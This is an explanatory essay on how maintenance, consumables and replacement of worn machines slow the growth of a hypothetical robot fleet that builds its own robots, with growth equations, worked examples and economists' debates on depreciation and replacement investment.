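# Maintenance, wear and replacement in a robot economy that builds its own robots

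## Robots that build robots, and the objection from wear

The industrial explosion is the hypothesis that physical production could accelerate once artificial intelligence can direct it without human labour. Factories today need people but cannot make them, so an economy that keeps building machines soon runs short of workers to run them. If AI systems could operate robots as competently as people operate their own bodies, factories could build their own workers. Robots, machine tools, smelters and power plants could then be used to produce more of the same, and the larger stock would produce even more.

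The name comes from the research organisation Forethought, whose *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) divides the process into three stages. At first people do the physical work under AI direction, then autonomous robot factories take over, and eventually very small machines build things on an atomic scale. The self-copying begins with the autonomous factories.

Forethought expects self-replication to take an array of machines spread over many factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Only the whole array could reproduce, and most of it would not look like a robot. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a technical analysis by the researcher Damon Binder, estimates that if such an economy grew as fast as it could, construction would account for about a fifth of output, machinery for 17 percent, and robots for 1.4 percent. Most wear in a robot economy would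 therefore occur in lathes, furnaces, cranes and buildings, and only some of it in robot joints.

Published estimates of the early doubling time cluster around a year. Forethought gives this as a rough estimate, assuming present-day physical technology and plentiful AI to run it, though its appendix ends with "a few years". In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses US government tables of what each industry buys from every other and finds that output could double about once a year. If people consumed half the output, he estimates that doubling would take 20 months. By comparison, the world's stock of robots took six years to double the last time, according to Forethought.

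### A fleet of 1,000 robots

In this example, a fleet of 1,000 robots makes goods worth 800 robots in a year. "Robot" here means a robot plus its share of the factories, tools and power supply behind it. The fleet is a stock, a quantity that exists at a given moment, and its output is a flow, a quantity per unit of time. Dividing the flow by the stock gives the gross production rate, *a*, which is 0.8 per year.

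Of the 800, the equivalent of 50 goes to ongoing upkeep, and another 100 replace robots that have worn out, which economists call replacement investment. The fleet grows by the remaining 650.

| Quantity | Robots' worth per year | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gross production (*a*) | 800 | 0.80 |
| Running upkeep (*m*) | 50 | 0.05 |
| Loss to wear (*δ*) | 100 | 0.10 |
| Net growth (*g*) | 650 | 0.65 |

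The doubling time is how long the stock takes to reach twice its size. At a constant 650 robots a year, the second thousand would take about a year and a half. But the new robots go to work too, so the yearly addition grows with the fleet. The doubling time is therefore ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by *g*, or nearly 13 months. If the fleet never needed servicing and never wore out, *g* would be 0.8 and the doubling time a little over ten months. The example assumes that people consume none of the output and that a robot is productive from the day it leaves the line.

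Published figures for robot growth are easy to confuse because some measure yearly production, a flow, and others measure the number of robots in use, a stock. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that this number was doubling every six months. Their estimate is of a flow that started from almost nothing, while Forethought's six-year figure refers to a stock. Factories could double their yearly output without enlarging the working fleet if as many robots retired as entered service.

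The 150 robots' worth of upkeep in the example covers maintenance, consumables and replacement. Maintenance and consumables together make up 50. Maintenance includes inspection, adjustment and repair, along with spare parts such as a new gearbox for a robot's elbow. Consumables are the things that production uses up, such as cutting inserts, lubricants, welding electrodes and furnace linings. A shop that cuts twice as much metal goes through roughly twice as many inserts. The other 100 is for replacing retired machines, which is needed only at the end of their service life, so a robot that lasts ten years needs no successor until then. An owner who spends less on maintenance saves money this year but has to scrap the machine sooner.

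### Why depreciation is not wear

The 100 robots lost in the example no longer work. Companies and governments publish depreciation, which is a loss of value, rather than the number of machines that stop working. OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), the manual that many statistical offices follow, separates depreciation from any loss in a machine's productive efficiency.

Depreciation is least closely tied to wear in company accounts, where it is usually a way of allocating past spending to later periods, as Open Risk Manual's *Depreciation* defines it. A firm that writes off a $100,000 robot evenly over five years books $20,000 a year, whether the robot runs constantly or is never used. Market value can be just as loosely tied to physical condition. Lumen Learning's economics course gives the example of a new car that loses 15 to 20 percent of its value when the buyer drives it off the lot,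 though it has barely worn.

National accountants come closer, but they too count more than wear. *Obsolescence and Depreciation* (Ahmad, Aspden and Schreyer, 2005) lists what statisticians agree should go into the depreciation figure: deterioration, obsolescence that owners could foresee, and exhaustion, which is the value an asset loses as its remaining life shortens. Suppose all 1,000 robots are new, and each will work perfectly for exactly ten years and then stop. After one year the fleet can still produce as much as before, but each robot has only nine years of work left. A statistician would therefore record a loss of about a tenth of the fleet's value (somewhat less after discounting future years), or nearly 100 robots' worth of depreciation, even though no robot wore out.

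Obsolescence widens the gap between depreciation and physical wear. When a better robot comes on the market, the old ones lose value even though they do the same work as before. Binder notes in his technical analysis that a large share of measured US depreciation is of this kind. He also points to a bias in the other direction. Under official depreciation rates, a machine loses the same fraction of its value each year however hard its owner works it, so the rates may be too low for equipment with moving parts that runs around the clock. An official rate can therefore overstate or understate physical wear, depending on the machine and how it is used.

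National accounts treat maintenance separately from depreciation. European accounting rules from the 1990s, set out in *Intermediate Consumption (P.2)*, class ordinary repairs and inexpensive hand tools as intermediate consumption, meaning inputs that production uses up. Spending that improves an asset or extends its original working life counts as investment. The IMF's *Clarifications on the distinction between maintenance and capital repairs for intangible assets* confirms that the 2025 international standard keeps the same general line between the two. The United Nations draft of that standard lists intermediate consumption and depreciation as separate deductions from output. Value added, which is output minus intermediate consumption, therefore already excludes maintenance that a factory buys in but still includes depreciation. A growth estimate based on value added would count that maintenance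 twice if it subtracted it again, and would be too high if it left out depreciation.

### The objection

People who work with industrial machinery tend to find the hypothesis naive about what keeps machines running. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd roughly estimated how fast humanoid robots could join the workforce and concluded that converted car factories might produce a billion a year in under five years. In the LessWrong discussion of the piece, one commenter described the flights into Monterrey, a Mexican city full of new, highly automated plants. Most of the passengers, the commenter wrote, are technicians, many of them on their way to service equipment that their employers built. When a servo motor or touch sensor fails in a robot, two technicians may have to fly in, perhaps from another continent, and bill for several days. The commenter expected AI to learn to diagnose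 and repair robots soon enough, but expected sensors and electromechanical parts to improve much more slowly.

Todd answered that he had assumed the robots would last only three years, which would leave little time for costly repairs, and that a large fleet would have repair shops as common as garages. He guessed that a car's yearly maintenance costs under 10 percent of its price. The rejoinder was that an average American car covers 45,000 miles in three years, while a car run 20 hours a day, like Todd's robots, would cover about a million and go through two engines and three transmissions, if it lasted that long. By this reasoning, 22 times the use would require 22 times the maintenance, which at Todd's 10 percent would cost 220 percent of the purchase price each year.

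In the example, this figure would mean the fleet cannot grow. If it is a yearly figure, 1,000 robots need 2,200 robots' worth of upkeep and make only 800. If it covers the whole three years, upkeep still takes more than 730 a year, and with 100 retirements the fleet shrinks. The calculation is crude. It multiplies the top of a guess, treats a family car as a model for industrial equipment, and ignores that a car driven 22 times as far also does 22 times the work. But the optimistic estimates rely on machines that work day and night, so they have to include the wear from those extra hours as well as the output. Todd's short service life doesn't avoid the problem either. A fleet that loses a third of its robots every year needs less maintenance but more replacement, and in the example its doubling time rises from 13 months to 20.

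The robotics newsletter General Robots gives a much lower figure. It assumes a humanoid needs service twice a year, with each visit costing about $1,000 in shipping and repair and another $1,000 in lost work, or about $4,000 a year. That is 4 percent of the price of a $100,000 robot, close to the running upkeep in the example, and 13 percent of the price of the $30,000 robot in Binder's calculations. The twice-a-year rate was not measured on a working fleet, but is what the newsletter considers pretty good reliability for cutting-edge hardware.

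Torben Klarl, an economist at the University of Bremen, builds the engineers' worry into a growth model in *Fragile Robots, Economic Growth and Convergence* (2022). He objects that models of automation usually let every robot run at full capacity without extra wear. He makes the depreciation rate depend on utilisation, as *δ* = *β*^φ/φ, where *β* is how intensively owners use their machines and φ is greater than 1. Wear then rises faster than use, which gives owners a reason to run their robots below full capacity. In his simulations, the standard assumption of full use overstates output per unit of capital by about 40 to 72 percent. The simulations use plausible parameter values rather than data from observed robots, but they show that leaving out this extra wear can cause a large error.

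Maintenance depends on parts suppliers as well as technicians. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gearboxes that trade a motor's speed for torque. Denain and Rivière calculate that current world output of the scarcest types would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers bought the entire supply. Using reducers as spares for old robots leaves fewer for new ones. An economy without human labour would need to make all such parts, and the tools that make them, before it could keep its robots running, let alone multiply them. One sceptic in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to a hundred million or more robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

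Ordinary investment data also support the objection from wear. Most investment in rich countries only offsets depreciation. In the US, this is true of about three-quarters of what firms invest, according to Conversable Economist's *Gross and Net US Investment* (2026). Binder, who believes in the explosion, agrees that most reinvestment today replaces worn-out capital. If the same proportion held for the fleet of 1,000, about 560 of the 750 robots' worth of goods left after running upkeep would go to replacement, and fewer than 190 would be additions. The fleet would then double every 3.7 years.

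How fast a robot fleet can grow despite wear depends on how large upkeep is relative to gross production. Everyone in this argument accepts that machines wear out, and that a fleet able to make 800 robots a year could spare some of them. If upkeep takes 150 of those robots a year, the fleet doubles in about 13 months. If upkeep takes 700, doubling takes seven years, and if it takes all 800, the fleet stops growing.

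## How upkeep lowers the growth rate

Four rates determine how fast a fleet of machines grows: how much each machine makes in a year, how much it uses in running upkeep, how quickly machines wear out, and how much of the output goes into building more machines. The fleet of 1,000 robots reinvested everything. When people also consume some of the output, only a share *s* of what is left after running upkeep goes into new machines.

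### The net growth equation

Let *K* be the number of machines in use. In a year they make goods worth *aK* machines. Running upkeep uses up *mK* of this and leaves (*a* − *m*)*K*. People consume part of the remainder and invest the share *s*, so *s*(*a* − *m*)*K* new machines enter service. Over the same year *δK* machines wear out. The stock therefore changes at the rate

d*K*/d*t* = *s*(*a* − *m*)*K* − *δK*

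and dividing by *K* gives the net growth rate:

*g* = *s*(*a* − *m*) − *δ*

Fleet size cancels out, so a fleet of a thousand machines grows at the same percentage rate as a fleet of a billion. As long as the four rates stay constant, the fleet grows exponentially and doubles every ln 2/*g* years.

If *K* stands for the value of the machines instead of their number, *δ* becomes the depreciation rate used in the national accounts. The gross production rate must then be measured as output per dollar of the depreciated stock, or the two sides of the equation will not match.

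*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economists' models, uses almost the same equation. Capital grows by *sAK* − *dK* a year, where *d* is depreciation and *A* is the number of machines a machine can build per year. In the usual growth models, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, because there are no extra workers to run it, but it wears out just as fast. Replacement eventually absorbs all investment, and growth stops unless technology improves. Once machines can do all the work of making machines, output grows in proportion to the stock, so replacement never absorbs all investment and wear slows growth without stopping it.

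When Trammell and Korinek state how fast consumption grows in their example, they drop the depreciation rate *d* and treat capital as growing at *sA*. This makes little difference if *A* is very high, as they assume. With *A* at 0.8, half of output saved and 10 percent depreciation, it would overstate the growth rate of capital by a third.

Their equation also has no term for maintenance, which is normal in the field. McGrattan and Schmitz (1999), in *Maintenance and Repair*, point out that most models of the whole economy include no further decisions about a machine after it is bought. They cite a Canadian survey in which spending on maintenance and repair was generally large relative to investment. Omitting maintenance causes no error if *A* already excludes it, because *A* then equals *a* − *m*. If *A* is a machine's gross production, the omission overstates growth by *sm*.

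### Fast and slow fleets

If people consume nothing, then *s* = 1 and *g* = *a* − *m* − *δ*. In that case, upkeep takes a fraction (*m* + *δ*)/*a* of output, and the doubling time is *a*/(*a* − *m* − *δ*) times as long as it would be without upkeep. The table applies these formulas to three fleets with the same upkeep (*m* = 0.05 and *δ* = 0.10) but different rates of production.

| Gross production rate (*a*) | Output taken by upkeep | Doubling time without upkeep | Doubling time with upkeep | Increase |
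|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5% | 4.2 months | 4.5 months | 8% |
| 0.8 | 19% | 10.4 months | 12.8 months | 23% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 2.8 years | 6.9 years | 150% |

Machines in the two fleets are equally durable. For every 100 machines in use, each fleet needs 15 machines' worth of upkeep a year, but the fast fleet makes 200 new machines in that time and the slow fleet makes 25. Upkeep is therefore a minor use of output in an economy that copies itself in a few months, but the main use in one that takes several years.

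The slow fleet's doubling time is also much more sensitive to errors in the estimated rate of wear. Raising *δ* from 10 to 11 percent adds six days to the doubling time at *a* = 0.8 and nine months at *a* = 0.25. Rough depreciation figures are therefore adequate if the estimates of a one-year doubling are right, but not if robots would reproduce three times more slowly.

Upkeep also raises the gross rate a fleet needs to grow at a given pace. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments for very fast growth, sets the threshold for explosive growth at 30 percent a year. With the upkeep in the table and full reinvestment, a fleet needs a gross rate of at least 0.45 to grow that fast.

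The model in that review splits capital into two stocks, the hardware that runs AI workers and everything else, each with its own depreciation rate. The two rates affect output growth through their average, weighted by how much each stock contributes to production. If hardware contributed 60 percent and lost 25 percent of its stock each year, while other capital lost 5 percent, the combined *δ* would be 17 percent. A single *δ* for a mixed fleet is the same kind of average, so a short-lived component that contributes a lot to production can raise it substantially.

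### Why consumption makes wear bite harder

If people consume half of what remains after running upkeep, the fleet with *a* = 0.8 has a growth rate *g* of 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.10, or 0.275, and doubles in 2.5 years. Without any upkeep, it would grow by 40 percent a year and double in 1.7 years. Upkeep lengthens the doubling time by 45 percent, about twice as much as when people consume nothing.

In the example of 1,000 robots, the fleet produces the equivalent of 800 robots and uses 50 of that for running upkeep. People consume the equivalent of 375, and the other 375 are new robots. Because 100 old robots wear out however much people consume, replacements make up 27 percent of the new robots, compared with 13 percent under full reinvestment.

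With consumption included, the lengthening factor becomes

1/(1 − *m*/*a* − *δ*/(*sa*))

Only *δ* is divided by *s*, so consumption magnifies the effect of retirements but not that of running upkeep. This is because maintenance and consumables come out of output before people take their share, so they reduce both consumption and the output left for building robots. Replacements come entirely out of the output left for building.

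This result depends on whether people consume a share of output before or after replacement. If they consumed half of what remained after replacement, the 1,000 robots would gain 325 in a year and double in 2.1 years. Upkeep would lengthen the doubling time by the same 23 percent as before. Models with a fixed saving rate, such as Trammell and Korinek's, subtract consumption from gross output. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder instead considers a planner who weighs consumption today against consumption later, and applies the resulting saving rate to growth after depreciation. In his illustration, consumption cuts growth from 0.59 to 0.32 a year and lengthens doubling from 1.2 to 2.2 years, but it does not magnify the effect of wear.

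Wear can also change how much people want to save, since it reduces what they earn from owning machines. *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor* (Ray and Mookherjee, 2021) shows that income in an automated economy grows without limit if at least some households are patient enough. In this report's notation, the condition is roughly *β*(1 + *a* − *m* − *δ*) > 1, where *β* is how much a household values consumption next year relative to the same consumption now. At *a* = 0.8, a machine returns 65 percent a year after upkeep, and a household with a *β* above 0.61 is patient enough. At *a* = 0.25, the return is 10 percent, and the household needs a *β* above 0.91. Most people are probably patient enough in both cases, but the lower return leaves much less room for impatience or for fear that someone will confiscate or destroy the machines.

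### When a fleet shrinks

A fleet grows only if the new machines outnumber those that wear out, which requires

*a* > *m* + *δ*/*s*

With *m* = 0.05 and *δ* = 0.10, the threshold is 0.15 if people reinvest everything, 0.25 if they reinvest half, and 0.55 if they reinvest a fifth. The slow fleet in the table, which doubles every seven years under full reinvestment, would stay the same size if people consumed half its output. Below the threshold, starting with more machines does not help, because output and losses both rise in proportion to the fleet's size. The fleet would shrink unless factories run by people kept adding to it.

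The same condition applies to a single machine. If a tenth of the fleet retires each year, machines last ten years on average. With *a* = 0.8, each machine makes 7.5 others over its life, beyond covering its own running upkeep. With *a* = 0.25, it makes two. The fleet grows only if each machine makes more than one other over its life, counting only the output that people reinvest.

Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, build this threshold into a model of humanoid robots. Their paper, from November 2026, treats humanoids as a second population alongside people. Human-run factories supply most of the early growth, and the model adds a hypothetical channel through which robots make more robots. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with those above, that channel on its own follows

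d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*r*e^(*fx*) − *δ*)

Here *x* is the number of robots in billions, *r* is the number that each robot makes per year while the fleet is small, and *δ* is the share that retires each year. The parameter *f* is feedback from the size of the fleet on each robot's productivity, which rises as the fleet grows if *f* is positive and falls if *f* is negative. With no feedback, the growth rate is *r* − *δ*, the same as the net growth equation with *r* in place of *s*(*a* − *m*).

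Zaccone and colleagues define the production–feedback number, (*r*/*δ*)e^(*fx*), as production divided by retirement. The robot-made fleet sustains its own growth only when this number exceeds one.

Feedback can move a fleet across the threshold as it grows. Suppose robots make 8 percent of their number each year and 10 percent retire, so that a small fleet dies out. With *f* = 0.10, the strongest positive feedback in the paper's tests, production would overtake retirement once the fleet passed 2.2 billion robots. People would have to build the fleet up to that size before it could grow on its own. Negative feedback can instead stop a growing fleet. If robots make 13 percent of their number each year, 10 percent retire and *f* is −0.05, growth stops at about 5.2 billion.

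Zaccone and colleagues also calculate what it would take for humanoids to match the human population by 2100, starting from a billion in 2050. If human-run factories kept up their production and feedback were zero, robots would have to add a net 3 percent to their own number each year. With an average life of ten years, they would have to build 13 percent of their number each year, and ten of every 13 robots they built would be replacements. Replacements take up so much of the output because growth is far slower than in the industrial explosion estimates, which makes this an extreme case of the slow-fleet problem.

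They then varied five uncertain inputs across 4,096 combinations, this time leaving out human-run factories once robots began making robots. The gross rate needed to match human numbers by 2100 had a median of 0.178 a year, and 95 percent of the results lay between 0.095 and 0.34. Service life, which ranged from 5 to 20 years, had the largest effect on this rate, ahead of the feedback and the year in which robots start to build robots. The number of humanoids in 2025 had almost no effect.

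No robot population yet makes its own successors, so Zaccone and colleagues had no production data from which to estimate the feedback and chose its range by assumption. Their figure of a billion robots in 2050 comes from a Morgan Stanley forecast. Their model uses a single rate *r* for mining, power, chips, components and assembly. It also assumes that every robot is equally likely to retire in a given year whatever its age, although real machines fail more often as they get old. They consider the threshold more robust than any crossover date. That is fair, but partly because any stock grows when additions exceed losses, which makes the threshold close to a matter of accounting.

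Trammell and Korinek suggest one source of negative feedback: land and natural resources, which machines cannot reproduce. When such a resource is essential to production, output per machine falls as machines multiply. Without better technology, replacement eventually catches up with output, as in the usual growth models, but the effect can be very gradual. If land earns 5 percent of income, as in their example, each doubling of the machines lowers output per machine by about 3.4 percent. A fleet that began at *a* = 0.8 would double about 48 times before it reached the threshold of 0.15, and some other limit would surely stop it first.

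Ray and Mookherjee use the term "self-replication" for a different threshold: whether machines and robots can produce more robot services at a finite cost without any human labour. In one of their examples, robot-making requires both machinery and labour, and a robot does a fixed fraction of a person's work. If that fraction is a half or less, it takes more than one robot's work to supply one robot's worth of new services, no matter how much machinery is available. Robot-making then still needs people, and robots become more expensive as wages rise. This condition does not depend on depreciation, so robots that met it could still wear out too quickly for the fleet to grow.

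### Costs that follow the stock, the hours or the output

So far *m* and *δ* have been fixed yearly fractions of the stock, but some upkeep varies with use. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder notes that buildings, pipelines and other passive structures deteriorate mainly through weathering and corrosion, regardless of use. Equipment with moving parts wears roughly in proportion to the work it does. The amount of consumables needed depends on output. In Binder's model, a ton of steel requires the same physical inputs however many hours a week the mill runs.

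Let *h* be the hours that machines run relative to today, so that *h* = 2 means twice as many. Let *v* be the yearly upkeep and loss that comes with the passage of time, *w* the part that comes with running at today's hours, and *c* the share of output that consumables use up. With full reinvestment, the growth rate becomes

*g* = (1 − *c*)*ah* − *wh* − *v*

Longer hours raise every term except *v*. Doubling the hours therefore spreads the same weathering over twice the output but does not reduce wear per item produced. The table shows the difference for two of the fleets above, whose total upkeep at today's hours is 15 percent of the stock.

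| Hours and type of upkeep | Doubling time at *a* = 0.8 | Doubling time at *a* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's hours | 12.8 months | 6.9 years |
| Double hours, all upkeep fixed per year | 5.7 months | 2.0 years |
| Double hours, all upkeep proportional to hours | 6.4 months | 3.5 years |

If wear depends on use, a forecast that assumes it depends only on time would be a year and a half too optimistic for the slow fleet. Binder calculates the same error for the US economy. His main figures use official depreciation rates, which are fixed per year. If depreciation instead rose in proportion to output, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points a year lower with factories at emergency production levels, and about 9 points lower with every plant running 168 hours a week. Those are small reductions for an economy that could double in about a year. The proportional assumption also overstates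 depreciation for structures. Klarl's assumption that wear rises faster than use would reduce growth further.

The type of upkeep also determines whether working longer can make a shrinking fleet grow. A fleet with *a* = 0.10 and upkeep of 0.15 shrinks by 5 percent a year. Going from one shift to three would raise production to 0.30. If upkeep stayed at 0.15, the fleet would grow by 15 percent a year. If upkeep also tripled, to 0.45, the fleet would shrink by 15 percent a year, because each hour of work would still add more upkeep than production.

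The use of consumables rises with output. If consumables were the only upkeep and took 19 percent of production, every fleet, whether fast- or slow-growing, would take 23 percent longer to double, and none would shrink. Consumables and running wear are hard to tell apart while machines work at a constant speed, because they rise together. When better software gets more work out of each hour, the machines use more consumables per hour but may not wear faster. A robot that wastes fewer movements may weld more car bodies for the same wear on its joints, but it will use more electrodes.

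Continuous running may also make each repair more expensive. Licandro and Puch argue in *Capital utilization*, a study of business cycles, that firms should do more maintenance in recessions because repairing machines is cheaper when they are stopped than when they are in use. A fleet that works day and night has no idle hours for repairs. Stopping a machine to repair it reduces output, in addition to using parts and labour, and the lost output lowers *a* instead of appearing in *m*.

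Owners can also do more maintenance so that fewer robots need replacing. *Tax Policy and Maintenance Behavior* (Mejia 2024) adds a term to the growth of capital for the loss that maintenance prevents, so the effective *δ* depends on *m*. If raising *m* from 5 to 7 percent cut *δ* from 10 to 6 percent, the fleet with *a* = 0.8 would grow by 67 percent a year instead of 65. More maintenance raises the growth rate as long as each additional robot's worth of maintenance saves more than one robot from retirement.

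How much maintenance owners do depends strongly on its cost relative to replacement. Using records of locomotives and freight cars at seven large US railroads from 1999 to 2023, Mejia estimates that when maintenance becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to new equipment, firms do about 2 percent less of it. If robot owners behaved similarly, a fall in the price of new robots would lead them to repair less and scrap sooner. A forecast that lowered *m* for this reason but held *δ* constant would overestimate the fleet's growth.

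## Why a fast-growing machine fleet has little to replace

The net growth equation assumes that the same fraction of a fleet's machines, *δ*, wears out every year, whatever their age. Most machines work for years before they need replacing, so a fleet's losses also depend on how old its machines are. If machines last 12 years, those retiring today entered service 12 years ago, when a growing fleet was smaller and made fewer machines. A fleet that doubles every year made 1/4,096 as many machines then as it does now, so one in every 4,096 machines it builds today is a replacement.

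### Retirements when machines have a fixed life

Suppose every machine lasts exactly *L* years, and new machines enter service at a yearly rate *P* that grows at the rate *g*. Output *L* years ago was *P*e^(−*gL*), and all of those machines retire now. As a share of new production, retirements are therefore

e^(−*gL*)

The share of new production that goes to replacing worn-out machines halves each time the fleet doubles within a machine's lifetime. If the fleet doubles every year, replacement takes an eighth of new production when machines last three years and about a thousandth when they last ten.

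The stock consists of everything built in the last *L* years, which adds up to *K* = *P*(1 − e^(−*gL*))/*g*. Dividing retirements by this gives the share of the stock that retires each year:

*g*/(e^(*gL*) − 1)

The table applies both formulas to machines that last 12 years.

| Growth rate (*g*) | Retirements as a share of new machines | Share of the stock retiring each year | Average age of machines |
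|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 8.3% | 6.0 years |
| 5% | 55% | 6.1% | 5.4 years |
| 10% | 30% | 4.3% | 4.8 years |
| 20% | 9% | 2.0% | 3.8 years |
| 69% (doubles yearly) | 0.02% | 0.02% | 1.4 years |

A fleet of constant size has as many 11-year-old machines as new ones. In a fleet that doubles every year, half the machines are less than a year old and three-quarters are less than two. At 5 percent annual growth, which is fast for an ordinary economy, more than half of new machines still go to replacing old ones.

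Statisticians have long used this arithmetic to estimate national wealth. Goldsmith (1962) tabulated the stock of assets as a multiple of current annual investment in *The Elementary Algebra of National Wealth Estimation*. For assets that last 20 years, the stock is 20 times current annual investment if investment is constant, but only about nine times if investment grows by 10 percent a year.

Machines of the same type do not all retire at the same age. At ordinary growth rates this hardly matters. According to Goldsmith, allowing for the spread raises the estimated stock by little more than 5 percent at most. The spread has a larger effect on retirements in a very fast-growing fleet, because the machines that fail early come from recent, much larger batches. If service lives followed a bell curve around 12 years with a standard deviation of three, a fleet that doubled every year would use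 about 0.2 percent of new production for replacements, which is nearly ten times the figure in the table but still very little.

### The rate hidden in robot statistics

Data on industrial robots provide a check on the formula under real, uneven growth. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, collects yearly installations from nearly all suppliers. For every country except Japan, it estimates the stock by adding up the last 12 years of installations, so a robot drops out of the count after 12 years. Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2022), in *Tracking the Rise of Robots*, calculated the yearly loss this method implies by subtracting each year's installations from the year-end stock and comparing the remainder with the stock a year earlier.

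Between 1993 and 2019, the implied loss averaged 6.9 percent a year for the world's robots and 4.0 percent across individual countries. Both figures are below the 8.3 percent that a 12-year life would give in a fleet of constant size. Some countries had no loss in some years, as happens when a country bought its first robots less than 12 years earlier. The world rate ranged from 4.6 to 9.8 percent. It can exceed 8.3 percent when an unusually large batch of robots reaches the end of its 12 years, which cannot happen under the steady growth that the formula assumes.

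These figures confirm the arithmetic but are not evidence of how long robots last, because the federation does not observe owners scrapping their robots and considers the 12-year life uncertain. Still, the choice of method affects estimates of how many robots exist. Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2021), in a longer working paper of the same title, note that researchers who rebuild the stock from installations typically assume a constant loss of 10 percent a year. When Jurkat and colleagues tried constant rates of 5, 10 and 15 percent, 5 percent came closest to the federation's count.

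### Constant wear and fixed lives compared

If machines fail at a constant rate, a month-old machine is as likely to fail as one that has run for 11 years, so a young fleet loses as large a share of its machines as an old one. If a twelfth of the fleet failed each year, the average life would still be 12 years. But a fleet that doubled every year would lose 8.3 percent of its machines annually instead of 0.02 percent, and replacements would take 11 percent of its production.

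To see how this affects growth, let *b* be the number of new machines that each machine in use adds per year, after running upkeep and consumption. In the earlier notation, *b* = *s*(*a* − *m*). New production *P* is then *bK*, and substituting this into the formula for the stock gives

*g* = *b*(1 − e^(−*gL*))

Because *g* appears on both sides, it is easiest to find by trial and error. The table compares fixed lives with a constant yearly loss of 1/*L*, for a fleet with *b* = 0.8.

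| Average service life | *g* with fixed lives | Doubling time | *g* with constant loss | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 0.80 | 10.4 months | 0.72 | 11.6 months |
| 5 years | 0.78 | 10.6 months | 0.60 | 13.9 months |
| 3 years | 0.70 | 11.8 months | 0.47 | 17.8 months |
| 2 years | 0.51 | 16.2 months | 0.30 | 27.7 months |
| 1.5 years | 0.25 | 33 months | 0.13 | 62 months |

If every machine lasts exactly 12 years, replacement barely slows the fleet's growth. Even a three-year life adds less than a month and a half to the doubling time. Growth falls quickly as lives drop below three years, and it stops when machines last only 15 months.

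Growth stops in both columns when *bL*, the number of machines that one machine builds over an average life, falls to 1. Above that threshold, growth also depends on when machines fail. Under a constant rate of loss, many fail young, and the machines they would have built never get to build others.

Assuming fixed lifetimes changes some of the earlier results. With Todd's three-year robots, the example fleet of 1,000 doubled in 20 months when a third of it retired every year. If each robot lasts exactly three years, the fleet doubles in 13 months. The slow fleet, with *a* = 0.25, doubled in 6.9 years when it lost a tenth of its machines every year. If each machine lasted exactly ten years, the fleet would double in 4.4 years.

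A fleet that grows very slowly gains little from its age structure. Zaccone and colleagues calculated that humanoids with an average life of ten years would have to build 13 percent of their number each year to grow by 3 percent. If every robot lasted exactly ten years, they would have to build 11.6 percent, and nearly three-quarters of the new robots would still be replacements.

### From Engels's spindles to the replacement dispute

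In 1867 Karl Marx asked Friedrich Engels, who was a manufacturer, what factory owners did with the money they set aside for wear before a machine needed replacing. Takatera's *Economics of Depreciation Financing* reproduces the reply. Engels imagined a cotton spinner with 1,000 spindles, worth £1 each, that would each last ten years. Every year the spinner set aside a tenth of the purchase price of the spindles in use and bought more spindles with the money. By the time the original 1,000 had worn out, the mill had 1,593, though its owner had invested none of the profits. The spindles were still worth only £1,000 in total, because many were partly used up.

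*Valuation, Depreciation and the Rate-Base*, a text on valuing industrial plant, gives a related rule. If parts last *n* years, the yearly replacement bill of a plant that keeps growing approaches one *n*th of its total replacement cost but never reaches it.

In 1953 the economist Evsey Domar compared depreciation with the cost of replacing retired machines under steady growth, assuming that owners write off each machine evenly over its life. In the notation used here, Takatera gives Domar's ratio of replacement to depreciation as *gL*/(e^(*gL*) − 1). When *gL* is 1, as with ten-year machines and 10 percent annual growth, depreciation equals 63 percent of gross investment and replacement 37 percent.

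If a fleet doubled every year and each machine lasted 12 years, replacement would be 0.2 percent of depreciation. A forecast of the number of working machines that subtracted depreciation would therefore subtract nearly 500 times too much.

Economists later argued over whether replacement is a constant share of the capital stock. From 1963 Dale Jorgenson maintained that replacement approaches a constant share for almost any pattern of retirement. Feldstein and Rothschild (1974), in *Towards an Economic Theory of Replacement Investment*, argued that a constant rate set by technology is wrong "even as an asymptotic limit". They also examined how interest rates and tax laws affect replacement.

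Bitros (2010), in *The Puzzle of the Replacement Ratio in the Context of Renewal Theory*, found that the two sides had used the same model and proved compatible theorems. The share is independent of the machines' ages only if all capital decays at the same constant exponential rate. Otherwise, it settles at a constant value only if investment becomes a constant fraction of the stock, so that the stock eventually grows at a steady rate. Of the more than 60 empirical studies Bitros counted over four decades, 83 percent rejected a constant share and about 12 percent supported it.

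When a fleet grows steadily, the share of it replaced each year is constant, but that share depends on the growth rate. With machines that last 12 years, it is 8.3 percent in a fleet of constant size and 0.02 percent in one that doubles yearly. If machines had fixed lives, replacement rates observed in a slow-growing economy would therefore be far too high for a fast-growing one.

In today's slow-growing US economy, depreciation equals most of investment. DBnomics' *Table 5.2.5. Gross and Net Domestic Investment by Major Type* (2025), a copy of the official accounts, puts private investment outside housing at $4.02 trillion in 2024. Depreciation on the same kinds of assets was $3.19 trillion, or 79 percent of that investment, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Net fixed investment* (2025). Equipment accounted for about 40 percent of the depreciation, according to the bureau's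 *Private domestic investment* (2025).

Replacing retired machines probably takes a smaller share of gross investment than depreciation does. In Domar's table, when depreciation is 79 percent of gross investment, replacement is 61 percent. This is only a rough guide to the US, because official depreciation there does not write assets off evenly, as Domar's does. Even so, the high share partly reflects slow growth. Under Domar's assumptions, if growth were ten times faster and assets lasted as long as they do now, replacement would take less than 1 percent of gross investment.

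### Early failures and short-lived parts

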